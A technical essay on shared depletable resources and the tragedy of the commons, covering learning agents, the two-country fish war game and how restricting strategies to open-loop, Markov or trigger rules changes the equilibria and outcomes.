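# Cooperation among learning agents that share a depletable resource, and what restricting their strategies does

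## Shared stocks, learning agents and the kinds of restriction

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep users out of and that shrinks for everyone else when one user takes some. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing land are the usual examples. Food in a shop differs because the seller can turn away anyone who does not pay, and a weather forecast differs because one more listener does not use it up. Human-made systems can also be common-pool resources, and Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) name irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The users may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Researchers study when users who decide separately will take too much, and which rules stop them.

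How much harvesting is too much depends on how the resource renews itself. A renewable stock, such as a fish population, regrows at a rate that depends on how much of it is left. Perolat and colleagues distinguish the stock, the amount present, from the flow of new units that users can harvest. Overharvesting today shrinks the stock and therefore tomorrow's flow. A finite stock, such as a battery charge or a fixed sum of money, does not regrow, so no harvest can continue forever, and its users must decide when to use it and how to divide it. A capacity that refills every round, such as a network link or a set of processors, returns in full regardless of past use, and any part left idle is wasted. The typical failure for this kind of resource is overload, when total demand in a round exceeds the capacity.

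### Regrowth and the largest lasting harvest

The standard model of a renewable stock is logistic growth. Write S for the stock, K for the carrying capacity (the size at which the population stops growing by itself) and r for the growth rate of a small, uncrowded population. The stock then grows in each round by

G(S) = rS(1 − S/K).

Growth is slow when S is small, because there are few parents, and when S is near K, because the population is crowded. It peaks at S = K/2, where the derivative r − 2rS/K is zero and growth equals rK/4. This amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per round that regrowth can replace indefinitely.

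With K = 100 and r = 0.8, the maximum sustainable yield is 20 units per round, at a stock of 50. In each round, regrowth is calculated from the stock at the start of the round and added, and then the catch is subtracted. If four agents take 5 units each, they remove exactly what grows back, and the stock stays at 50. If each takes 6, the total catch of 24 exceeds regrowth by 4 in the first round, and the stock falls to 46. Over the next six rounds it falls to 41.9, 37.3, 32.1, 25.5, 16.7 and 3.8. In the eighth round, the stock plus regrowth is only 6.7 units, so the agents exhaust it when they try to take 24.

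The fall speeds up because a stock below K/2 regrows less the smaller it gets. By the seventh round the shortfall has grown from 4 units to almost 13. Heavier fishing still yields more at first. After eight rounds the four agents have caught 174.7 units in total, against 160 for a group that kept to 5 each per round. The restrained group's total passes theirs only in the ninth round, so anyone who compared catches earlier would have rated the group that was depleting the stock higher.

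### Why separate users take too much

If only one of the four agents goes up to 6 and the others stay at 5, the total of 21 is one unit more than the stock can regrow, and the stock runs out in the seventeenth round. By round twenty the group has caught 52 units fewer than if all four had stayed at 5. If the agents split what is left in the last round of fishing in proportion to their demands, the agent that took more loses 0.6 of those units, and each of the others loses 17.1. Up to round nineteen, the agent that took more was ahead. The incentive therefore depends on how far ahead an agent looks, but for a long stretch the one that takes more keeps the whole gain while the others bear nearly all of the damage.

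*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) gives the general form for a single round. Agent i puts in an effort xᵢ and earns xᵢA(X) − cxᵢ, where X is the total effort of all N agents, c is the cost of a unit of effort and A(X) is the average return on a unit, which falls as X rises. An extra unit of effort lowers the return on everyone's effort, and when all agents put in equal effort, the agent who adds the unit bears 1/N of the total loss.

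If the return falls in a straight line, A(X) = a − bX, the size of the error can be calculated. The social optimum is the total effort a single planner would choose to maximise the total payoff X(a − bX − c), and it equals (a − c)/2b. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Here each agent raises its effort until a − c − bX − bxᵢ = 0, and adding up the N conditions gives X = N(a − c)/((N + 1)b). Total effort in equilibrium is therefore 2N/(N + 1) times the optimum. Four agents put in 1.6 times the optimal effort and earn 64% of the optimal payoff. As the number of agents grows, the total payoff approaches zero.

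Economists also expect zero profit under open access, where anyone may join. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overexploitation in fisheries to the sea's lack of economic rent, meaning profit beyond costs. More boats come as long as fishing is profitable. Li and colleagues model this with a catch proportional to both effort and stock, Y = qES, where E is effort and q measures how well the gear works. At a price p per fish, entry stops when pqS = c, which gives a stock of c/(pq). If c/(pq) is 20 in the example above, the stock under open access settles at 20, with a yield of 12.8. The most profitable stock is 60, midway between 20 and the carrying capacity, with a yield of 19.2. A planner who accounts for the cost of fishing therefore keeps more fish in the water than the maximum sustainable yield requires.

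This holds for a planner who values the future as much as the present. Li and colleagues point out that the optimal stock shrinks as the planner discounts later profits more heavily, and that a sole owner may rationally use up a resource that grows more slowly than money in the bank. A depleted stock therefore does not by itself prove that its users failed to cooperate.

### Hardin's claim and Ostrom's answer

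The popular version of the argument comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman considers buying one more animal. His gain is nearly +1, since he keeps the proceeds, while his share of the harm from overgrazing is only a fraction of −1, since all the herdsmen bear it. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* traces the reasoning to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who wondered in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so stunted.

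Hardin proposed private property or, where fences are impossible, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" through laws, taxes and fines. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay widely influential but conceptually flawed, because Hardin attributed the problem to free will in a world of limited carrying capacity and left out the earlier economic literature on property rights, including Gordon's paper.

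The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged Hardin's argument with field studies of many fishing, herding and irrigating communities that had managed a shared resource for generations without selling it off or handing it to the state. Li and colleagues summarise the eight design principles she drew from the cases that lasted, including clear boundaries, effective monitoring, penalties that start small and grow with repetition, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Ostrom accepted that strangers who cannot talk to each other tend to overharvest, which experiments with tokens confirm, but she rejected the assumption that users cannot change the rules of their game. She and Hardin were closer on the need for rules than their reputations suggest, since the pasture he described had no rules and the communities she studied had written their own.

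### How agents come to a harvest

The equilibrium calculation above assumes that agents know the payoffs and can work out the best reply to everyone else, but learning agents start out knowing less.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Perolat and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the agent estimates, for each observation and action, the total reward that will follow. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one. After every step, it moves the estimate closer to the reward it just received plus the best estimate for the situation it has reached. A single agent with a renewable stock to itself learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, the agents were independent learners, meaning that each learned from its own rewards and treated the others as part of its surroundings.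 Those surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too, which violates the method's assumption that the surroundings follow fixed rules. Restraint is also rewarded less reliably than it is for a lone agent, since another agent may harvest the unit left to regrow. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) claims that groups of reinforcement learners cannot avoid depletion without some extra mechanism, such as punishment or reputation.

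Imitation works by comparison between agents. In the usual equation, the share x of agents who consume little changes at the rate x(1 − x)(payoff of low consumers − payoff of high consumers), so the better-paid habit spreads. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) couples the shares of low and high consumers to the state of the resource. High consumption is the dominant choice while the resource is plentiful, and the outcome depends on the incentives near depletion, where a suitable policy keeps the resource from running out. Without such a policy, imitation has a weakness in a shared stock. Everyone suffers the same depletion, so the greedy agent earns more than its neighbours in every round, even while it is ruining them all. In the four-agent example, a copier comparing agents at any point before the end would see 6 beating 5.

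A language model, a program trained on large bodies of text to continue a passage, chooses its harvest after reading a prompt in which the experimenter describes the stock, the rules and the earlier catches. The model writes out some reasoning and then a number. Its parameters usually stay the same from round to round, so any adaptation during a run comes from the text added to the prompt. The model also draws on what it learned in training, which may well include the tragedy of the commons.

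### Where learning leads

Economists long defended the Nash equilibrium as the outcome that players eventually reach, but no general result supports this. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that after seven decades of attempts nobody knows a learning rule that players can compute efficiently at each step and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) seemed to settle the question by proving that in some games no dynamics converge. According to Biggar and colleagues, that proof applies much less widely than it seemed to, because it relies on a demanding definition of convergence and on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences among its payoffs that almost no game has. Convergent rules exist for other games. One is to choose an equilibrium and move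 straight towards it, but computing a step of that rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that every convergent rule faces a similar computational barrier.

These are worst cases, and convergence is more common in typical games. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players relative to the number of actions, a simple dynamic settles in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have an equilibrium without randomisation. Convergence is easier still in the straight-line commons game of the previous pages. It is a potential game, meaning that a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its effort, and Biggar and colleagues list potential games among the few classes with convergence results. But in that game, suitable learners converge to overuse of the resource.

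Many games also have more than one equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, use the example of two people who want to attend a concert together but differ over Bach and Stravinsky. Both choosing Bach is one equilibrium, both choosing Stravinsky is another, and in a third each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. Two programs competing for one free slot face a similar problem. Repetition adds many more equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. Restraint and permanent overuse can therefore both be equilibria, and which one learners reach may depend on their starting point and chance.

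### What a restriction restricts

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. An outsider who wants a better outcome can intervene at four points.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example with four agents and a stock of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Action restriction | What an agent may do in a round | Nobody may take more than 5 |
| Policy-class restriction | Which rules an agent may follow | The catch must be a constant fraction of the stock |
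| Change to rewards | What an action earns | A fine for every unit above 5 |
| Change to information | What an agent can observe | All agents see the stock, or each other's catches |

Hardin's examples fall in different rows. The ban on bank robbery removes an action, whereas the parking meter lets the driver stay all day but makes it expensive. For fines, Li and colleagues derive the condition that the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from overharvesting. If cheating is worth 1 unit and inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be above 4, though it can be smaller if inspectors catch more.

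Policy-class restrictions can, for example, limit agents to open-loop or Markov strategies. An open-loop strategy is a schedule of harvests fixed at the start. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, here the stock, and not on who did what before. Both exclude trigger strategies, in which agents hold back until somebody overharvests and then punish by harvesting more. The folk theorem relies on such conditional threats to support restraint, so a limit on memory may remove the cooperative equilibria and leave the wasteful one.

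Bowling and Veloso analysed how limits on agents affect equilibria in general. They separate limits that produce another ordinary game, with fewer actions or different rewards, from limits on the set of policies. A game changed in the first way still has an equilibrium, at least when agents discount future rewards, but limits on policies can destroy every equilibrium. Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors between players who may not randomise. In each of the nine pairs of fixed choices, at least one player gains by switching. Plain Q-learning, which is designed to learn a fixed choice for each situation, therefore cannot settle in such a game against other learners that seek a best reply.

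Letting the players randomise does not always solve this problem. Bowling and Veloso constructed a game with several states in which each player had to use the same mix of actions in every state, and no equilibrium existed even though the players could blend permitted policies freely. An agent that cannot see the stock is restricted in the same way, since it must use the same mix of actions whether the stock is plentiful or scarce. Bowling and Veloso also proved that, with discounted rewards, an equilibrium exists if each agent can set its behaviour in each state independently of its behaviour in other states and can blend its options there. A cap on the catch meets this condition, but a rule that harvests a constant fraction of the stock does not, because the fraction chosen for one stock level fixes the catch at all others. An equilibrium may still exist under such a rule, but the theorem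 does not guarantee it.

They also show that any Nash equilibrium a restriction still permits remains an equilibrium. This is almost trivial, but easy to forget when designing a rule. In the four-agent fishery, a cap of 6 leaves the run to exhaustion unchanged. A cap of 5 prevents it until a fifth agent arrives and the permitted total rises to 25.

Policies and information are less separate than they appear in the table. An agent that cannot observe the stock can follow only rules that ignore it, so hiding information also shrinks the policy class, and revealing information enlarges it. Pretorius (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, treats the information structure as a design choice for engineered learners with limited memory, computation and bandwidth, and finds that different structures lead to different outcomes. In *Improved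 Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), the agents see neither the stock nor the number of participants. Without a shared signal, they either fish too little or deplete the stock, and depletion becomes more likely as the problem grows. Adding a signal that all of them can observe leaves their permitted actions unchanged but lets them learn conventions about who harvests when, and both the stock and the harvest improve.

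### Measures of success

The obvious measure is total harvest, which Perolat and colleagues call efficiency and compute as the sum of all agents' rewards divided by the number of rounds. Over twenty rounds, the four agents who take 5 score 20, and the four who take 6 score 8.7. The ranking depends on the length of the trial, since over eight rounds the agents who take 6 score higher.

One measure of the stock's health is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Steady fishing over twenty rounds gives 10.5, and steady fishing until the stock collapses in the eighth round gives 4.5. The average is convenient for comparing runs, but it reflects when harvests happen, not how much stock is left, so a stock one bad round away from collapse can score well. The number of rounds until exhaustion, or the share of runs in which the stock lasts to the end, measures survival directly. If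 the resource is a capacity that refills, there is no stock to exhaust, and the frequency of overloads is used instead.

Equality rests on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With Rᵢ for the total reward of agent i,

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Equality, E, is 1 when all agents receive the same reward. If one of four agents takes everything, E is 0.25, and this minimum falls towards zero as the group grows. E does not measure waste, so the four agents who empty the stock together still score 1.

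All three measures describe a group as it stands, so a restrained group may score well only because it contains no one who would exploit it. A test for this adds a greedy agent or substitutes one for a member, lets it take as much as the rules allow, and checks whether the stock survives and whether the newcomer earns more than the others. This test overlaps with the definition of a Nash equilibrium but is stricter in one respect, because it requires the stock to survive, while equilibrium requires only that an agent not gain by deviating. In the four-agent fishery, an agent that raises its take from 5 to 6 ends slightly worse off after twenty rounds than if it had kept to 5, so an agent that looked that far ahead would not take the extra unit. One that did not look that far ahead would still empty the stock in the seventeenth round.

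## The two-country fishing game

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same sea. Each decides alone how much to catch, and the fish they leave behind breed the next year's stock. The game is simple enough to solve by hand. Levhari and Mirman had the fishing disputes of the time in mind, though they conceded that the real conflicts involved more than their model covered. Later economists kept the same fish stock and payoffs and changed only which strategies the countries may use, which isolates the effect of restricting those strategies.

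### The planner's catch

Write x for the stock at the start of a round and C for the total catch. The countries fish first, the remaining fish breed, and the next stock is

(x − C)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

An unfished sea settles at a stock of 1 in the units used here. With α = 0.5, leaving 0.25 in the sea gives a stock of 0.5 in the next round. A country's payoff in a round is the logarithm of its own catch, so each further fish is worth less than the one before, and a round with no catch has a payoff of minus infinity. A payoff one round later counts β times as much, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Fishing costs nothing and the countries do not compete for buyers, so they affect each other only through the stock.

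A planner who runs the whole fishery can test a plan by making a small change to it: leave slightly more fish this round and catch everything that grows from them in the next, so that all later stocks stay as they were. If y is the amount left in the sea, one more unit left there adds αy^(α−1) to the next stock. Under the best plan, this change brings neither a gain nor a loss. Write c for each country's catch this round and c′ for its catch in the next. An extra unit is worth 1/c now and 1/c′ later, so the condition is

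1/c = β · αy^(α−1) / c′.

If the planner takes the same share of the stock every round, catches grow in proportion to the stock, and the condition reduces to y = αβx. The planner therefore leaves a share a = αβ of the stock and catches the rest, regardless of how many countries divide the catch.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the planner leaves 45% of the fish each round. The stock settles at 0.45 and yields 0.2475 per round. The maximum sustainable yield is 0.25, at a stock of 0.5, and the planner's yield is lower only because of discounting.

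### Two countries that watch the stock

Levhari and Mirman's countries have no planner. Each follows a Markov strategy, choosing its catch from the current stock alone, and in the solution they found, each takes a constant fraction λ of whatever stock there is. To derive λ for n countries, repeat the small change above for one of them. When it leaves an extra unit in the sea, the other n − 1 countries see a larger stock in the next round and take (n − 1)λ of the growth. The country that saved gets only the remainder, so its condition is

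1/c = β · αy^(α−1) · (1 − (n − 1)λ) / c′,

which gives y = a(1 − (n − 1)λ)x. In equilibrium all n countries take λ, so y is also (1 − nλ)x. Setting the two equal gives

λ = (1 − a)/(n − (n − 1)a), and the share left in the sea is a/(n − (n − 1)a).

The table gives the long-run results for α = 0.5 and β = 0.9. The row for one country is also the planner's solution.

| Countries | Share of the stock each takes | Long-run stock | Total catch per round | Catch per country | Catch per country under a planner |
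|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 17.2% | 0.141 | 0.121 | 0.024 | 0.050 |

A country that saves fish loses 35.5% of the extra fish to its rival when there are two countries, and 69% to its rivals when there are five. Each of the five countries takes a much smaller share than either of the two, but together the five leave less than half as much fish in the sea.

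The overfishing brings larger catches at first. Two countries that start on an unfished sea catch 0.710 in the first round, against 0.550 under the planner, and 0.382 in the second, against 0.369. From the third round on, they catch less than they would under the planner. Over the whole future, and from any starting stock, switching to the planner's rule would benefit each country as much as catching 11% more fish in every round. With five countries, the figure is 66%.

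These formulas depend on a convenient match between the growth law and the logarithmic payoff. *Fish Wars* extends them to any number of countries and to coalitions among them. De Feo, Fabbri and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction*, solve the planner's problem and find a symmetric Markov equilibrium for a stock that migrates between regions, some of which are reserves. Their growth laws include logistic growth, but each law requires its own payoff function, which for logistic growth is −1/c instead of the logarithm.

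### Catches announced in advance

Now suppose the countries are limited to open-loop strategies, with each announcing all its catches in advance. Amir and Nannerup (2000) solved the fishing game for this case in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. If one country leaves an extra unit in the sea, the other still catches exactly what it announced, so all the resulting growth goes to the country that saved. The factor 1 − (n − 1)λ disappears from the condition, which becomes the planner's. Two selfish countries therefore follow the planner's path without any agreement or threats, and each takes half the catch. Amir and Nannerup note that the result also holds for other growth and payoff functions and for countries that differ from each other.

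On the planner's path, each country takes 27.5% of the stock. This path is an equilibrium if each country's strategy is a list of dated amounts, but not if it is the rule "take 27.5% of whatever is there", because the best reply to that rule is to take 39.9%. A rival that takes a percentage catches less when the stock falls, so it bears part of the loss from the other country's overfishing. If the two countries take turns choosing the best reply to each other's latest percentage, their choices go from 39.9% to 33.1% to 36.8% and approach the Markov equilibrium of 35.5%.

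The good result requires each country to commit to its announced catches even when the stock is no longer what everyone expected. Suppose the fishery is at the planner's steady state and a bad season reduces the stock left to breed from 0.2025 to 0.1925. If both countries go on taking 0.124 each, the shortfall grows by about 11% a round at first and then faster. Eighteen rounds later the stock is 0.229, less than the 0.2475 that their schedules commit them to take in total. Under a rule that leaves 45% of whatever stock there is, the shortfall would halve every round. The schedule and the rule produce the same catches as long as nothing goes wrong, so Amir and Nannerup limit their proposal to settings where uncertainty plays no role.

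The model also needs a rule for when the announced catches exceed the stock. Amir and Nannerup let a country choose only catches that leave enough for the other's announced amount. This gives the other country first claim on the fish, so a country that overfishes early has to absorb the whole shortage itself. If the two shared the shortage, the rival would again bear part of the loss from overfishing and receive part of the benefit of restraint.

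Amir and Nannerup call the equilibrium subgame-perfect, meaning that its strategies remain best replies from any point the game might reach, including unplanned ones. The claim holds along the planned path, where a country that reconsidered would choose the same catches again, but not after the bad season, when both countries would want to cut their announced catches. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, more carefully call open-loop equilibria "weakly time-consistent" and reserve "strongly time-consistent" for rules that respond to the stock.

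Amir and Nannerup nonetheless think the result could be useful in regulation. A regulator could ask every fleet to submit a catch plan for a fixed number of years, without negotiation, and then hold each fleet to its plan. No fleet could gain by breaking its plan alone, because the best reply to a schedule is another schedule. They contrast this with quotas, which fleets often have an incentive to exceed. The contrast holds for quotas that the regulator resets as the stock changes, since those bring back the percentage rule, but not for a permanent quota in tonnes, which would itself be a schedule.

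The plans would also have to set the amount of fish caught. If they set boat-days instead, the catch would rise with the stock, and other fleets would again take part of whatever one fleet saved. If the countries sell in the same market, each ignores the effect of its own sales on the other's price, and open-loop play is no longer optimal. Amir and Nannerup mention the oil cartel OPEC as a case their result does not fit, because its members own their wells separately and affect one another through the price.

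Where the result applies, it can determine whether the stock survives. Amir and Nannerup consider fish that multiply by a constant factor g each round, with no crowding. The stock grows under open-loop play if g is above 1/β, but under the linear Markov equilibrium only if g is above (2 − β)/β. (Their text interchanges the two growth rates, but these limits follow from the strategies they derive.) With β = 0.9, the limits are 1.11 and 1.22, so a stock that grows by 15% a round would increase without end under announced catches but dwindle to nothing if the same two countries responded to its size. With five countries, the Markov limit rises to 1.56. *Extinction in common property resource models* derives a similar threshold for another solvable game, where survival also depends on the number of players and their impatience.

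### Threats that need memory

A country that remembers past catches can cooperate on condition that the other does. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) used the theory of repeated games to study retaliation between fishing countries. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out trigger strategies for Levhari and Mirman's model. Both countries follow an agreed path until one departs from it, after which both play the linear Markov equilibrium forever. Because this punishment is itself an equilibrium, carrying it out is in each country's interest as long as it expects the other to do so.

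In the example, a country that cheats on the planner's path does best to take 0.179 instead of 0.124. It still comes out ahead in the next round, with 0.136, because the stock has not yet fallen far. After that it catches less than it would have by complying, and its catch sinks towards 0.103. Whether cheating pays therefore depends on how much the country cares about later rounds. In Cave's analysis, as Amir and Nannerup present it, the planner's path is sustainable if

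β ln(2 − a) − β(1 − α) ln 2 − (1 − β) ln(1 + a) ≥ 0.

(Amir and Nannerup print 1 − a in the last term, but their preceding step gives 1 + a.) With α = 0.5, the condition holds when β is at least about 0.55 for two countries and about 0.60 for five. The minimum rises only slightly because a larger group makes cheating more tempting but also makes the punishment harsher.

Less patient countries can still improve on the Markov outcome, though impatience limits how much they can reduce their catch. If both start from the linear equilibrium for their discount factor β and agree to catch slightly less, then for any β above zero, a country that cheats loses more from later punishment than it gains immediately.

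The folk theorem for repeated games does not automatically apply to a shared stock. In an ordinary repeated game every round offers the same payoffs, but cheating in a fishery also leaves fewer fish, so punishment starts from a smaller stock. This matters little here, because the effect of one round of overfishing on the logarithm of the stock is multiplied by α each round. As β approaches 1, Cave's condition becomes ln(2 − α) ≥ (1 − α) ln 2, which is true for every α between 0 and 1. Sufficiently patient countries can therefore always sustain the planner's path. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* describes two decades of work that reached similar conclusions for other shared resources, always under certain conditions.

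Whether the threat sustains cooperation can also depend on the size of the stock. In Levhari and Mirman's game, cooperation requires the same patience at every stock level, but in other models of a jointly used asset, the threat works only above a certain level. Players who start below that level may first let the asset grow along an inefficient path and cooperate fully only once it is large enough.

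It is more doubtful that the countries would carry out the punishment. After one has cheated, both would gain by skipping the punishment and returning to the planner's path. A country that expects them to agree to this has less reason to comply in the first place. To address this problem, Cave defined a "renegotiation-proof" equilibrium for the fishing game, one that the players would not jointly want to abandon. He concluded that threats can make both countries better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation remains possible.

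The countries also have to detect cheating. With two countries and an exact growth law, each can work out the other's catch from the next season's stock. If growth were random, a country could not tell a bad season from cheating, and a strategy that punishes cheating forever would lead to permanent overfishing after the first bad season.

### Threats tied to the stock

A country can also make its restraint conditional without using memory, by holding back while the stock is above some level and fishing heavily once it falls below. This strategy is still Markov, but the country no longer catches a constant percentage of the stock.

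Many games with a shared stock have non-linear Markov equilibria alongside the linear one. Tsutsui and Mino found such equilibria in 1990. In 1993 Dockner and Long found them in a game between polluting countries and claimed that they mitigate the tragedy of the commons. According to Cai and colleagues, Wirl showed in 2007 that this claim holds only for payoff functions in which the elasticity of marginal utility, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, increases with consumption.

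A more basic objection was also that many of the early strategies specified actions only within a certain range of stocks. A player considering a deviation needs to know what the others would do if the stock left that range, so it is unclear in what sense these strategies formed an equilibrium. Extending them to all stock levels usually requires a jump, where an arbitrarily small change in the stock makes a player switch abruptly to a different action. In continuous time, the equation for the stock may have no ordinary solution at such a jump, and without a path for the stock nobody can calculate the payoffs.

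Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, describe two earlier ways around this problem and reject both. The first allows only continuous rules, but the best reply to another player's rule often involves a jump, so it is not allowed. Bowling and Veloso identified the same difficulty for restricted learners. The second, used by other economists, allows jumps but excludes the combinations of rules that caused trouble. What one player may do then depends on what the others have chosen, so the model is no longer a non-cooperative game in the usual sense. Jaakkola and Wagener instead define a solution more broadly, so that every combination of rules has a path and a payoff. They prove that, if there is only one stock, a player then has a unique best reply to almost any rules the others might follow.

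The application is a climate game in which the stock is carbon in the atmosphere, so overuse makes the stock too large. In the linear equilibrium, each country emits less when there is more carbon, and the others exploit this by emitting more, much as a fishing country exploits a rival that catches a percentage of the stock. In the best equilibria, the countries bring their emissions down to net zero at a low level of carbon. If carbon rises slightly above that level, all of them emit a little more and it drifts up to a much worse steady state. Each country stays at net zero to avoid this drift. If carbon falls slightly below that level, emissions jump and bring it back up.

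According to Jaakkola and Wagener, the linear equilibrium, which most of the literature focused on because it is easy to solve, is close to the worst that Markov players can do. Every other equilibrium in which a country's expected payoff changes continuously with the stock is at least as good from every starting point. In a calibrated example, the best equilibria close between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and the optimum. Some equilibria outside this group are worse than the linear one. At high levels of carbon, all countries may emit heavily because none could halt the rise alone. All of the equilibria are open to renegotiation, since each has some starting points from which the players would agree on a different course if they could pause and play again.

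A threat to punish whenever the stock is low can fail because a country can end the punishment by restoring the stock. Suppose two countries hold the stock at the planner's 0.45 but switch to the linear equilibrium, in which each takes 35.5% of the stock, whenever it is below that level. If one overfishes slightly, the stock dips just under 0.45 and both should start taking 0.160. But one country can take only 0.088 for a single round while the other punishes, which brings the stock back to 0.45 and ends the punishment. Compared with continuing the fish war, this is worth as much to that country as about 7% more fish in every round. It would therefore not carry out the threat, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. Under a trigger strategy with memory, restoring the stock would not end the punishment, because the other country would still remember the overfishing.

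Designers of Markov threats have to rule out this escape. Jaakkola and Wagener's countries could reverse a small rise in carbon near the good steady state, but the equilibrium strategies give them no incentive to. A rule can also become very complicated. Jaakkola and Wagener cite a 2022 result by Schumacher and colleagues that an equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to the best Markov payoff from every starting point at once, but getting closer requires more and more jumps.

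Cai and colleagues extend the numerical side of this work to a lake with two stocks of phosphorus, one in the water and one in the sediment, which can release phosphorus back into the water. Farms benefit from the activity that pollutes the lake. Cai and colleagues find that an equilibrium in which each user responds to the current state can come close to the cooperative solution. They also explain why such equilibria are hard to compute. A standard method repeatedly updates the value of each state and the best action in it. When there are several equilibria, these updates may never settle, because each user's best action depends on the others' rules. Learning agents that update their estimates in a similar way could have the same problem.

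### Markov play without overuse

Players overuse the stock in the linear equilibrium, but not in every Markov equilibrium. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised the Markov equilibria of a general class of games like Levhari and Mirman's and found some in which players do not overuse the stock. In one example, the players even leave more of the resource than a planner would. Yet every Markov equilibrium in these games gives suboptimal payoffs.

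A healthy stock therefore does not guarantee a good outcome for the users. In the fishing example, a stock of 0.55 yields the same 0.2475 a round as the planner's 0.45. Countries that stayed at 0.55 would have more fish in the sea and the same catch forever, but they would forgo a one-time catch of 0.10, which a planner who discounts the future would take. Jaakkola and Wagener report that some Markov equilibria of the climate game reach the social optimum. Dutta and Sundaram's result rules this out for fishing games, so how well Markov players can do depends on the model.

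Gerhard Sorger's *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* shows that if a standard renewable resource is productive enough, the game has infinitely many Markov equilibria, all of which lead to overexploitation. But for any number of rounds, some equilibrium keeps the stock close to its efficient level for at least that long, so players could manage a fishery almost perfectly for twenty years and still end up overusing it. If there are enough players, taking as much as possible from the start is also an equilibrium.

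In *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, Akao and Sorger (2012) prove that almost any path of a shared resource, sustainable or ruinous, is a Markov equilibrium path of some game. The path must follow a rule under which small differences in the stock grow by no more than a fixed factor L per round. The proof constructs a payoff function to fit the path, and the result is guaranteed only for discount factors up to 1/L². If differences can double each round, that limit is 0.25, which describes players who care very little about the future. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen in a given fishery, but it does refute the claim that memoryless users must always ruin a commons. Akao and Sorger also mention a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which the players preserve the resource even though the cooperative optimum would be to exhaust it.

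### Do more strategies bring more equilibria?

The open-loop game has the planner's path as its symmetric equilibrium, whereas trigger strategies sustain a range of outcomes. A regulator who wants a predictable outcome might therefore restrict the players' choice of strategies, but a smaller choice does not always mean fewer equilibria. *More strategies, more Nash equilibria* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2005) considers two-player games in which each player picks a number from a closed interval, payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff has a single peak for any choice by the other. It proves that narrowing the intervals in these games never increases the number of equilibria without randomisation.

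The fishing game fits these conditions if each country commits to one percentage of the stock and the permitted percentages are limited so that some fish always remain. The only equilibrium is then for each country to take 35.5%, and no cap can create a second one. A cap of 27.5% replaces this equilibrium with one at the cap, which is the planner's outcome, because each country would take more if it could.

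In other games a restriction can produce several equilibria at its limits. Bade and colleagues give an example with three equilibria when each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. Limiting both players to the range from 0 to 1/2 leaves only the equilibrium where each chooses 1/3. Limiting them further, to the range from 1/5 to 2/5, adds two equilibria at the limits, in which the players choose different numbers, and brings the total back to three. The theorem allows this because a restricted game never has more equilibria than the original, but a tighter restriction can still bring back multiple equilibria after a looser one has left only one.

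The theorem fails with three players. In one of Bade and colleagues' examples, each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the game has a single equilibrium. When the first player is limited to at most 1/2, the other two can settle either at 0 or at 1, and a second equilibrium appears. The theorem also fails when players have a short list of options instead of a range, because adding an option that is better than all others can eliminate the existing equilibria. It does not cover the step from schedules to percentages or from percentages to triggers, because a strategy in those classes is an entire rule rather than a single number.

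A restriction can also apply to the players jointly. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, several greedy groups each choose how intensively to extract a resource, while another group restores it. In infinitely many equilibria, the greedy groups destroy the resource, because once the others extract more than the restoring group can replace, no group can save it alone. Vahmian and Paarporn then permit only combinations of extraction rates that keep the resource alive. A single symmetric equilibrium remains, but its resource level falls as the number of groups grows. The joint limit removes the destructive equilibria by assumption, and someone has to enforce it, as with the first-claim rule for announced catches.

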